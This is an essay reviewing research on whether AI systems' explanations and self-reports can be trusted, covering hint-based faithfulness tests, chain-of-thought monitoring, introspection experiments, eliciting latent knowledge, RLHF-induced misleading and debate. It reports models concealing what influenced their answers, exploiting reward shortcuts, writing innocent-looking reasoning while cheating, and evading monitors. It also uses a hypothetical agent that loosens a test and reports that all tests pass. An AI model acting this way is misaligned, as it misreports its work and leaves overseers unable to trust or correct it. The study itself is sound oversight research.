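Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's explanation describes what actually produced its answer. It is hard to measure because researchers usually don't know what produced the answer, but they can supply a cause themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to Turpin and others, who showed in 2023 that suggesting an answer in the prompt could sway models whose explanations never mentioned the suggestion.

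In Young's version, a model first answers a four-option multiple-choice question. It then gets the same question with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, Young counts the hint as the cause and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges it.

Chen and others at Anthropic used such hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. In a further experiment, models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, and they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This result is more troubling than the first for an overseer whose agent may have learned shortcuts in the same way.

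Young then tested 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do consistently better. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint told the model | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|
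| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules most often and social pressure least often. For example, if the payment agent's instructions mentioned that the lead engineer had always disliked the rounding routine, the agent might rewrite it because of that remark but give only the lost cent as its reason.

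These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The figures above come from a language model that judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. Young also used a method that searched for telltale phrases first and sent only the unclear cases to other models. That method gave a rate of 97.3% for the expert hint, instead of 53.9%. A model can mention the professor and work through the problem without saying that the professor's opinion determined its answer. The choice of method also changes the ranking of the models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first by one method and seventh by the other.

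DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly double its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed. So an overseer can't treat any of these figures as the chance that her own agent's explanation is complete.

Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this to suggest that models suppress what they have recognised. That seems too strong, because the prompt was to select one answer and a short reply leaves out most things. Still, an overseer who reads only the final explanation will miss influences that she could have found in the chain of thought.

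The test has other weaknesses. A model might switch answers just because the prompt has changed, and with three other options, a random switch would match the hint a third of the time. The model would then be right not to mention the hint. A model that does mention the hint may still be wrong about everything else that affected its answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful explanations without planting hints in the questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each with different reasoning. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether the first of two rivers is longer and when asked whether the second is. The rates were as high as 13% for some models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. These low rates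 don't contradict the hint tests, which count only answers that a hint has changed, because most ordinary questions may give a model nothing to leave out. An agent's explanations could therefore be accurate most of the time and still omit the cause when something improper influences it.

### What an overseer can learn from the chain of thought

A chain of thought can be useful even if it isn't a faithful record of the model's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithfulness (whether the text reflects the model's internal computation) from monitorability (whether a monitor can use the text to detect some behaviour). In one study, they found signs inside the models that certain information was present and affected the output, but a monitor reading the text, even when it had the correct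 answer, did no better than one that always gave the more common verdict. In another, a monitor could tell which answers a hint had changed, though seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

Likewise, the overseer might learn from the chain of thought that the agent was about to loosen a test, without learning what made it do so. The overseer would still know enough to stop the change.

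Some newer models seem to be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what it writes while reasoning, though Anthropic considers this only weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Much of the evidence on both models comes from tests of what they *can* do, so it doesn't show how often they hide things in ordinary work.

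A model can probably hide less of its reasoning when it needs to write more of it down. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a finding by Emmons and others that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require a chain of thought. OpenAI similarly thinks that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The payment agent could hardly plan twelve hours of work without writing any of it down, but it could decide to rewrite one routine in a single step and leave no record of why.

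Developers can also make chains of thought less informative. The same paper cites work by Baker and others, who found that penalising bad reasoning during training led models to cheat while writing innocent-looking reasoning. A company that wants its agents' chains of thought to remain informative should therefore be careful about rewarding models for how their reasoning looks.

### Asking a model what is happening inside it

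An agent might leave out the real cause of its answer because it has no access to that cause. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models have any such access. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations when a prompt asked the model to talk about a particular word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represented that word. He then told the model that researchers might plant a thought in it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

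To succeed, the model had to report a planted thought and name it correctly. The report had to come before the model wrote the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the thought was planted at the best place and strength. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted thought. In one failed trial, with "ocean" planted, the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

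If a model notices 20% of planted thoughts and never raises a false alarm, its "yes" is much more informative than its "no" when it is asked whether a thought was planted. Suppose researchers plant a thought in half of all trials. Every "yes" is then correct, but a "no" lowers the chance that a thought was planted only from 50% to about 44%.

Other researchers have reproduced the basic result. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen and Llama. Qwen reported a planted thought in up to 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in up to 31.7%, depending on where the concept was planted. Neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen control trials. But the models named the right concept in at most about 14% of replies, and when Qwen named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald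 conclude that the models can detect that something is odd but not what it is, and then guess.

Even the detection was less reliable than the lack of false alarms suggests. At one setting, planting a concept also led Qwen to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported planted thoughts more often than it made either of these claims at that setting, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of the detection was real.

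Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are reporting on their own internal states. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations unaltered but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had shown Lindsey's result often reported planted thoughts in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt caused it" as a third answer, one model performed near chance and the other mostly answered that nothing had happened.

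*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides the best evidence on Lindsey's side by tracing how one open model detects planted concepts. Some internal features respond to the disturbance a planted concept causes and switch off others that would otherwise produce a "no". Before the later stages of its training, the model lacks this mechanism and raises false alarms 42.3% of the time, reporting a planted concept when there is none. After researchers removed the internal pattern behind the model's refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a model to refuse requests, or to deny having thoughts, may therefore suppress accurate reports about its internal state.

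These findings conflict less than they seem to. A smoke alarm has a real mechanism for detecting smoke but can't identify what is burning. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about a simple rule that prints a warning whenever some internal quantity gets too large. Such a warning could be useful to an overseer, but it wouldn't explain why the agent rewrote the refund routine. None of these experiments asked a model why it made a decision. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations, which is closer to the overseer's case, and that even in successful trials they may have invented the details they added.

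### People misreport their reasons too

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. They describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had freely chosen to. The participants' opinions moved towards what they had written, but when the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had thought the same as now. Since they didn't know their opinions had changed, they could hardly have explained why.

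According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, much as an observer would. Their explanations are therefore often correct when the real cause was obvious and plausible, and wrong when it wasn't. How easily people explain themselves doesn't indicate whether they are right. Almost anyone can readily explain why they took a job, but someone who recalls their mother's maiden name can usually say only that it came to them.

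*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) re-examines Nisbett and Wilson's best-known case, about how people chose between stockings, and defends a less bleak reading. It argues that sceptics have mistaken what introspection is supposed to be about. A person could know what they were thinking while choosing and still be wrong about what settled the choice.

The comparison should make the overseer more cautious about human explanations, without making AI explanations any more believable. A human engineer who says that he rewrote the routine because of the lost cent may sincerely be offering the most respectable reason he can think of.

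The engineer still has some advantages over the agent. His ideas about why people do things come from being a person and living among people. The agent learned largely from writing about people, so a reason that would be plausible for an engineer may have nothing to do with why the agent acted. Nisbett and Wilson's rule also doesn't fully apply to AI models. A professor's opinion is an obvious and plausible influence, yet the models in Young's study acknowledged relying on it only about half the time. Colleagues can also hold the engineer to his explanation. If he says that he rewrites code only when it loses money, they can object the next time he rewrites something that works.

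The overseer can use the restart check from the first section on the agent, which she can't do with the engineer. Suppose she restarts the agent 20 times with the old fault in place and 20 times with it fixed. If it rewrites the routine 18 times in the first set and 3 times in the second, the lost cent evidently matters. If it does so 18 times and 17 times, the explanation is probably wrong. She could then make the failing test pass, restart the agent again, and see whether that stops the rewrites. The restart check is the hint test in reverse, since she starts with the cause the agent reported and checks whether removing it makes a difference.

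### The Inconsistency Critique

*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) argues that we should evaluate what AI systems say about themselves as we evaluate their other claims, instead of dismissing it as a class. We already treat these systems as speakers rather than instruments when we challenge them, accept their corrections and rely on their answers. Yet when a system reports that it finds a problem interesting, many people who would believe what it says about the Battle of Hastings reply that it is only repeating its training data, although its statements about the battle also come from training data. Petruzella suspects that people treat the two differently because claims about feelings might create moral obligations. The paper doesn't argue that such claims are true.

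The obvious reply is that a model's claims about Hastings have different support from its claims about its own feelings. Historians examined evidence about Hastings and wrote down their conclusions, and developers trained models on what they wrote. The same training data describes what people feel, so it can teach a model the vocabulary of feelings without giving it any information about its own.

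Petruzella answers that human reports of feelings have no such chain of evidence behind them either, and that we trust AI's factual claims mainly because we can check them. We also accept people's reports partly because other people are biologically like us, but Petruzella doubts that this rules out relevant similarities in a machine. Anyone who rejects AI reports about inner states should therefore be able to say what evidence would change their mind.

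That last demand is fair. But if checking justifies our trust in AI on facts, we can treat the two kinds of claim differently without being inconsistent. Nobody has a record of which AI reports of interest or enjoyment were accurate, so we have no basis for similar trust in them. The overseer's question about the refund routine falls between the two. It concerns what went on inside the agent, but she can test the answer by restarting the agent, so she has no reason to dismiss such reports as a class.

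Petruzella is also right that a model's denials that it has feelings deserve as much scrutiny as its claims to have them, since training could produce either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 often noted that it might describe its circumstances positively only because of its training.

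## Whether accuracy on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones

An overseer needs a track record before she can rely on an agent's reports, unless she holds the strictest version of the assurance view, on which it is enough that somebody takes responsibility for what a report says. She can build that record only from reports she can check, but she needs the agent most for questions she can't check. Suppose she has confirmed a hundred of its test reports, and it now tells her that it did nothing harmful in twelve hours on a live system. Do those hundred reports give her any reason to believe this one?

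Even if an AI system's reports on a hundred checkable questions were all accurate, its reports on uncheckable ones might not be. One agent might report whatever it has found, while another reports whatever its overseer would find convincing. As long as she judges correctly, both agents will give her the same hundred accurate reports. By Bayes' rule, evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well can't favour either of them. So she can't tell from those reports which agent she has, and the difference between them will matter only once she can no longer check.

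### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turn this worry into a technical problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose predicted footage people would approve of. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to judge them by the predicted footage.

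If a plan put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief took the real one, the camera would still show a diamond. To predict this, the predictor would somehow have to take account of the picture. The system therefore contains the information that people need, and the problem is how to train it to report that information. Extra cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues worry that a sophisticated enough plan could fool every camera. They also think it is unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to guard against the system that is supposed to protect the diamond.

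To address this, developers could add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it answers honestly in complicated ones. However, two very different reporters would do perfectly in training. One, the "direct translator", finds what the predictor has calculated about the diamond and puts it in human terms. The other, the "human simulator", works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

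| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty stand | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it behind a false picture | A diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels people have supplied. If people label 1,000 simple cases correctly, both reporters match every label, so both have the lowest possible loss. A million more such cases wouldn't distinguish them. But if people get 20 of the labels wrong, training would favour the wrong reporter, because the human simulator makes the same mistakes and still matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 980.

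Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or the reporter that translates, and they find it plausible that translating is more natural for a model to learn. They reject a training method if they can describe even one possible case in which it would fail. This is a sensible standard for people worried about very powerful systems, but a method that fails it might still work nearly all the time.

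### Remedies and counterexamples

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers some remedies that would improve the training data. For example, a person who secretly tampers with the camera knows what she did, so she can correctly label footage that would fool everyone else. A reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would then get some training answers wrong. A reporter that simulated a viewer who checked for every trick a human could think of would get them right, but it would still miss a trick that depended on physics no human understands.

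AI assistants could help people label harder cases by teaching them more. Christiano and colleagues answer that a system may learn things from data far more efficiently than anyone, even with AI help, could explain them in a way people can follow. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

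Other remedies penalise the human simulator for how it works. Because it has to contain a model of how people reason, a penalty on complexity might eliminate it, but only if translation is simpler. If the predictor represents the room atom by atom, picking out the diamond may be more complex than predicting what a viewer would think. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness.

Developers could also compare answers across situations. A reporter that mentions tampering when people can see it, but denies it in an almost identical case where they can't, is probably simulating people. Christiano and colleagues think a bad reporter could learn to look consistent.

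The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, later held a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to a proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the proposal aims to reward reporters that respond to what is really happening. This would be an improvement, though a reporter might earn the reward by responding to some other hidden difference between the two worlds.

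In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress on the problem within a year. Five years later, no remedy appears to have met their standard. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which introduces experiments on the problem by the research group EleutherAI, says there is no surefire way to understand what trained models believe. Experiments can't rule out every possible failure, but they can show how often particular methods fail on real models.

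### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Collecting enough ratings is expensive, so developers usually train a second model to imitate the raters and use its scores as the reward.

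One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was right. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computing students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

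| Task | What the reward imitated | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot users' general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Simple tests like those people write | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluators could easily find its error because the program was more clearly organised.

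Mistakes in the experiment may explain much of these results, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the story, and the model in training saw only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. With little chance of learning to answer correctly, it learned to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. However, they reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators.

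The criticism is convincing, and the percentages in the table are a poor guide to what ordinary training does. They may be a better guide to training on questions that raters can't judge, since raters who can't see the story can't judge answers about it. The resulting model misled even people who could see the story. But during training the model usually couldn't have known the answer either, so the experiment doesn't show a model concealing what it knew. When Chandna and colleagues left the information missing but used the newer model, its accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling.

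*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study, suggests that the general worry is still justified. It reports that training on human feedback raised the share of responses with the top rating to more than 80%. On one benchmark, it also found large increases in all four kinds of misleading language it measured. One of these was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. If the payment agent loosens a test and then reports that all tests pass, it is paltering. An overseer who reruns the tests will confirm the report and add it to the agent's record of accurate reports, which will make the record look better than it should. Nobody seems to have repeated Wen and Zhong's study of human evaluators with its faults corrected and a leading model from 2026.

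### When the teacher knows less than the student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to study overseers who know less than the system they supervise. They replaced the human with a weak model. They trained this "teacher" on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger "student" on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct answers. Their measure is the share of the gap between teacher and strong model that the student recovers:

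gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's best score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the strong model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap between the teacher and the strong model, or half. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

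When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model for language tasks, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the weaker model's labels. On predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, which is closer to what developers need, models trained on a weaker model's labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

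This is encouraging, because the students trained on flawed labels didn't simply learn to imitate the teacher. They copied some of its mistakes, but larger students copied fewer. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why human overseers might get worse results. Future models will probably be good at predicting human behaviour, so human mistakes may be much easier for them to imitate than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4. And GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of human writing relevant to these tasks, whereas there may be no such writing on questions beyond human ability.

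More recent methods recover much more of the gap. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that the student is limited mainly by the teacher's quality and by training too long on the teacher's labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method that learns which labels to trust and discards the rest. In tests of general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the remaining labels did as well as students trained on correct answers, and sometimes better.

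In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods to predict chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, used no correct answers to search the strong model's internal activity for a "truth direction", a pattern that seems to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

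Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports mixed results when the researchers tried the agents' methods elsewhere. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but 47% in coding, and the second best made coding performance worse. One of the leading methods produced no statistically significant improvement when they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training system.

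The 97% is also hard to apply to an overseer's case, because the agents could submit their predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers. They never saw the answers, but they could use the scores to decide which methods to keep. An overseer has no such server for questions that nobody can check. She could choose a method by its success on checkable questions, but she would have to assume that the success carries over, which is what she wanted to find out.

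Whether accuracy carries over also seems to depend on how different the questions are. Researchers disagree about how much training on easy problems helps models with hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes earlier work in which it helped almost as much as training on hard problems, and other work in which it helped very little. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy problems usually helped with harder ones presented in the same form. When the harder problems were in a different form, it had almost no benefit or even made performance worse, unless the researchers changed the training to encourage transfer.

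These experiments measure skill rather than honesty, but they suggest where an overseer should be cautious. If the agent has reported test results accurately for small changes, she has more reason to trust its test reports on large changes than to trust its account of why it rewrote the refund routine.

In all these studies, the researchers had correct answers to score against. No experiment can measure accuracy on questions that nobody can answer, so applying good results to those questions always requires a further inference. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit in September 2026, when it expanded its account of how it had tested whether GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

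### Questions without an answer key

Some questions are hard to check because experts disagree about the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Nobody could carry out all the proposals and compare the results, so the study used the judgement of experienced researchers as the answer key.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. They estimate agreement at 77% for the 92 pairs that also had a clear difference between the two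 scores.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the models tested, choosing the experts' favourite 60% of the time. The others did about as well as chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, so small differences between models mean little.

Even a model that was always right would not get a perfect score, because the key contains experts' mistakes. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better and experts make mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² is roughly 0.77). A model that was always right would then match the key on only about 87% of the pairs, and the researchers would count the other 13% as its mistakes. By the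 same calculation, the original 53% agreement implies that each expert was right only about 62% of the time.

Even these figures may overstate how reliable the experts are. If the researchers share a mistaken view of what is worth studying, they will agree more often than they are right. They also had little time to judge each proposal. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. A model that disagrees with them might therefore have better or worse judgement than they do, and its score alone won't show which.

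An overseer can still discover some faults without knowing the right answer. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The order can't affect which proposal is better, so a model whose probabilities shift with it is unreliable whatever the right answer is. The overseer could likewise ask her agent the same question in different ways. Inconsistent answers would be strong evidence against trusting the agent, but consistent ones would give her only modest reason to trust it, since the human simulator could be consistent too.

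### Trusting experts further than we can check them

It seems that a record on checkable questions can sometimes support a belief about uncheckable ones, because people trust human experts in this way. A patient can tell whether her knee still hurts after an operation, but not whether the surgeon was right to replace one part of the joint and leave another. She may still reasonably believe the surgeon's explanation. But the surgeon could have the same record while being accurate only where patients can check, so she must have other grounds for thinking that the surgeon is also accurate where they can't.

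A surgeon probably wants her patients to recover, which gives her as much reason to be right about what they can't check as about what they can. In an AI system, training takes the place of such a motive, or at least shapes whatever motives the system has. If developers reward answers that convince raters, training encourages accuracy only on what the raters can check. If developers reward correct answers, including on planted faults that an ordinary rater would miss, training also encourages accuracy on some things raters can't check.

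When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often than those of models trained for approval. This is some evidence that overseers who use an agent's record on checkable questions to judge its answers to uncheckable ones should find out what its developers rewarded, as well as how often it was right.

Another reason to trust the surgeon is that other surgeons could expose her mistakes. They can judge what the patient can't, and they don't all share the same teachers or interests. Two copies of one AI model don't provide this protection. The next section considers whether rival systems arguing before a judge would.

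Many expert claims also become checkable later, which helps. Anyone can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse on the predicted day. If the payment agent reports that its new routine will refund customers correctly, the company can compare that with its accounts at the end of the month. By then thousands of customers may have received the wrong amount, but the company can still add the result to the agent's record.

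Later evidence is useful only if it bears on the original claim. *TastyBench*, another test of research judgement, asks models to predict how quickly papers will gain citations, but says that citations are probably a flawed measure of good research. A year without complaints would also be weak evidence that the payment agent had sent no data to an outside service, because a leak may go unnoticed for longer.

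Some questions are uncheckable only because checking them takes too long. An overseer can't spend a week reconstructing everything the agent did in each twelve-hour run, but two engineers could do it for a few runs if a complete log exists. They should choose the runs at random after the agent has finished, so that it can't be more careful on the ones they will check. If they examined 60 runs and found no false reports, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the agent's reports on similar work were false. Sixty weeks of checking is too much for most companies, but a testing organisation could do it on behalf of many. Because the sample was random, the result would also apply to the runs that nobody examined. It wouldn't apply to the agent's account of why it rewrote the refund routine, since the log would show only what the agent did and wrote, which may not include the reason.

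## What debate and other oversight schemes take on trust

Researchers have tried to protect overseers from false reports by having AI systems criticise or check one another. These schemes rely on either an opponent that gains by exposing false reports or a check that false reports are unlikely to pass. These safeguards replace assurance, so nobody has to take responsibility for what an AI system says.

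An overseer who questions the payment agent about its own report has no such protection. Researchers call this arrangement "consultancy". One model argues for an answer, and a weaker judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people usually review AI answers this way, although researchers mostly study consultancy as a baseline.

| Scheme | What happens | Whose word the overseer relies on | What takes the place of assurance |
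|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One system defends its own answer | That system's | Only her questions |
| Debate | Two systems argue before a judge | Neither's, but she assumes each would expose the other's errors | Opposed rewards |
| Splitting a task | Systems answer small questions and a person combines the answers | Every system that answered a part | Parts small enough to check |
| Nested oversight | A trusted system checks a stronger one, which then checks one stronger still | Every system in the chain | A small gap in ability at each step |
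| Machine-checked proof | A system writes a proof and a program checks each step | That of whoever wrote the checker and the theorem's statement | The check |

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors. Neither has to lie, because each can choose which answer to defend, and both may give the same one.

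"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when the losing side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge has heard only one line of argument, but Alice should have used a better objection to Bali if there was one.

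*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate might work for software. One AI system writes a change to a program, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing the calculation. The second disputes a single step, which depends on a library of shared code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the deployed software uses a different version. The overseer can look up the version in a minute without reading the rest of the change.

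Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they think needs testing for each kind of question. They also describe an informal game in which two people see a photograph of a cat and one of them must convince a judge that it shows a dog. When the honest player points out the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass. The honest player can answer that grass would continue above and below that spot, and can reveal one pixel to prove it.

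Irving and colleagues ran a formal experiment with programs instead of people. The judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters defending different digits chose them. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what a pixel showed. Irving and colleagues admit that debate needs evidence of this sort, since debating how a coin landed isn't useful if the coin is never revealed.

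The agent's reason for rewriting the refund routine is rather like that hidden coin. A second system could argue that the stated reason is implausible, but the overseer would still need something like the restart test to settle whether it is true.

Debate was meant mainly as a way to train AI systems. Once developers have trained a system this way, it can answer questions without an opponent. The overseer then gets a single report again, and has to trust that the training made the system honest. She can avoid this by holding a debate about the report.

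### What the mathematics proves

Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised judge, a program H that works quickly and makes no mistakes. Without a debate, H can settle questions whose answers are easy to check once somebody supplies them, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. In a debate about a question q, Alice can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

This means she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until H decides in her favour. If both debaters play perfectly, H can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

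Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can manage this. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 primes up to a million, which is more than the judge can count. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and she gives 41,538 up to 500,000 and 36,960 above it. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong, and Bob picks a half whose figure is wrong. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, only one number is left. The judge only has to add up Alice's figures in each round and check whether the last number is prime.

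But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and working that out on a large problem could take more computing than anyone has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs far less computing, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. The payment agent would have to document how and why every piece of its code works.

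### Errors that neither debater can find

Bob may also know that Alice's argument contains an error without being able to find it. Suppose they debate whether an enormous number is prime, and it is the product of two large primes. Both can use a quick test to learn that it isn't prime, but nobody has published a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of those ten claims is false. If the rules only let Bob choose a range to dispute, he has to guess, and Alice can divide his range into ten again. He will probably end up disputing a number that isn't a factor, and lose.

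Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that it arose naturally in earlier experiments. An agent could similarly support "the change is safe" with forty plausible claims, one of them false, and leave its critic unable to tell which one.

Prover-estimator debate gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims to pursue and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns points in proportion to his error. A person judges the final claim.

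Suppose Alice hides one false claim among ten so well that she can't find it herself. Bob can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and his estimate for it will be off by only 0.1. If she hides the error again in the next round, his estimate will probably be off by at most 0.01. She therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

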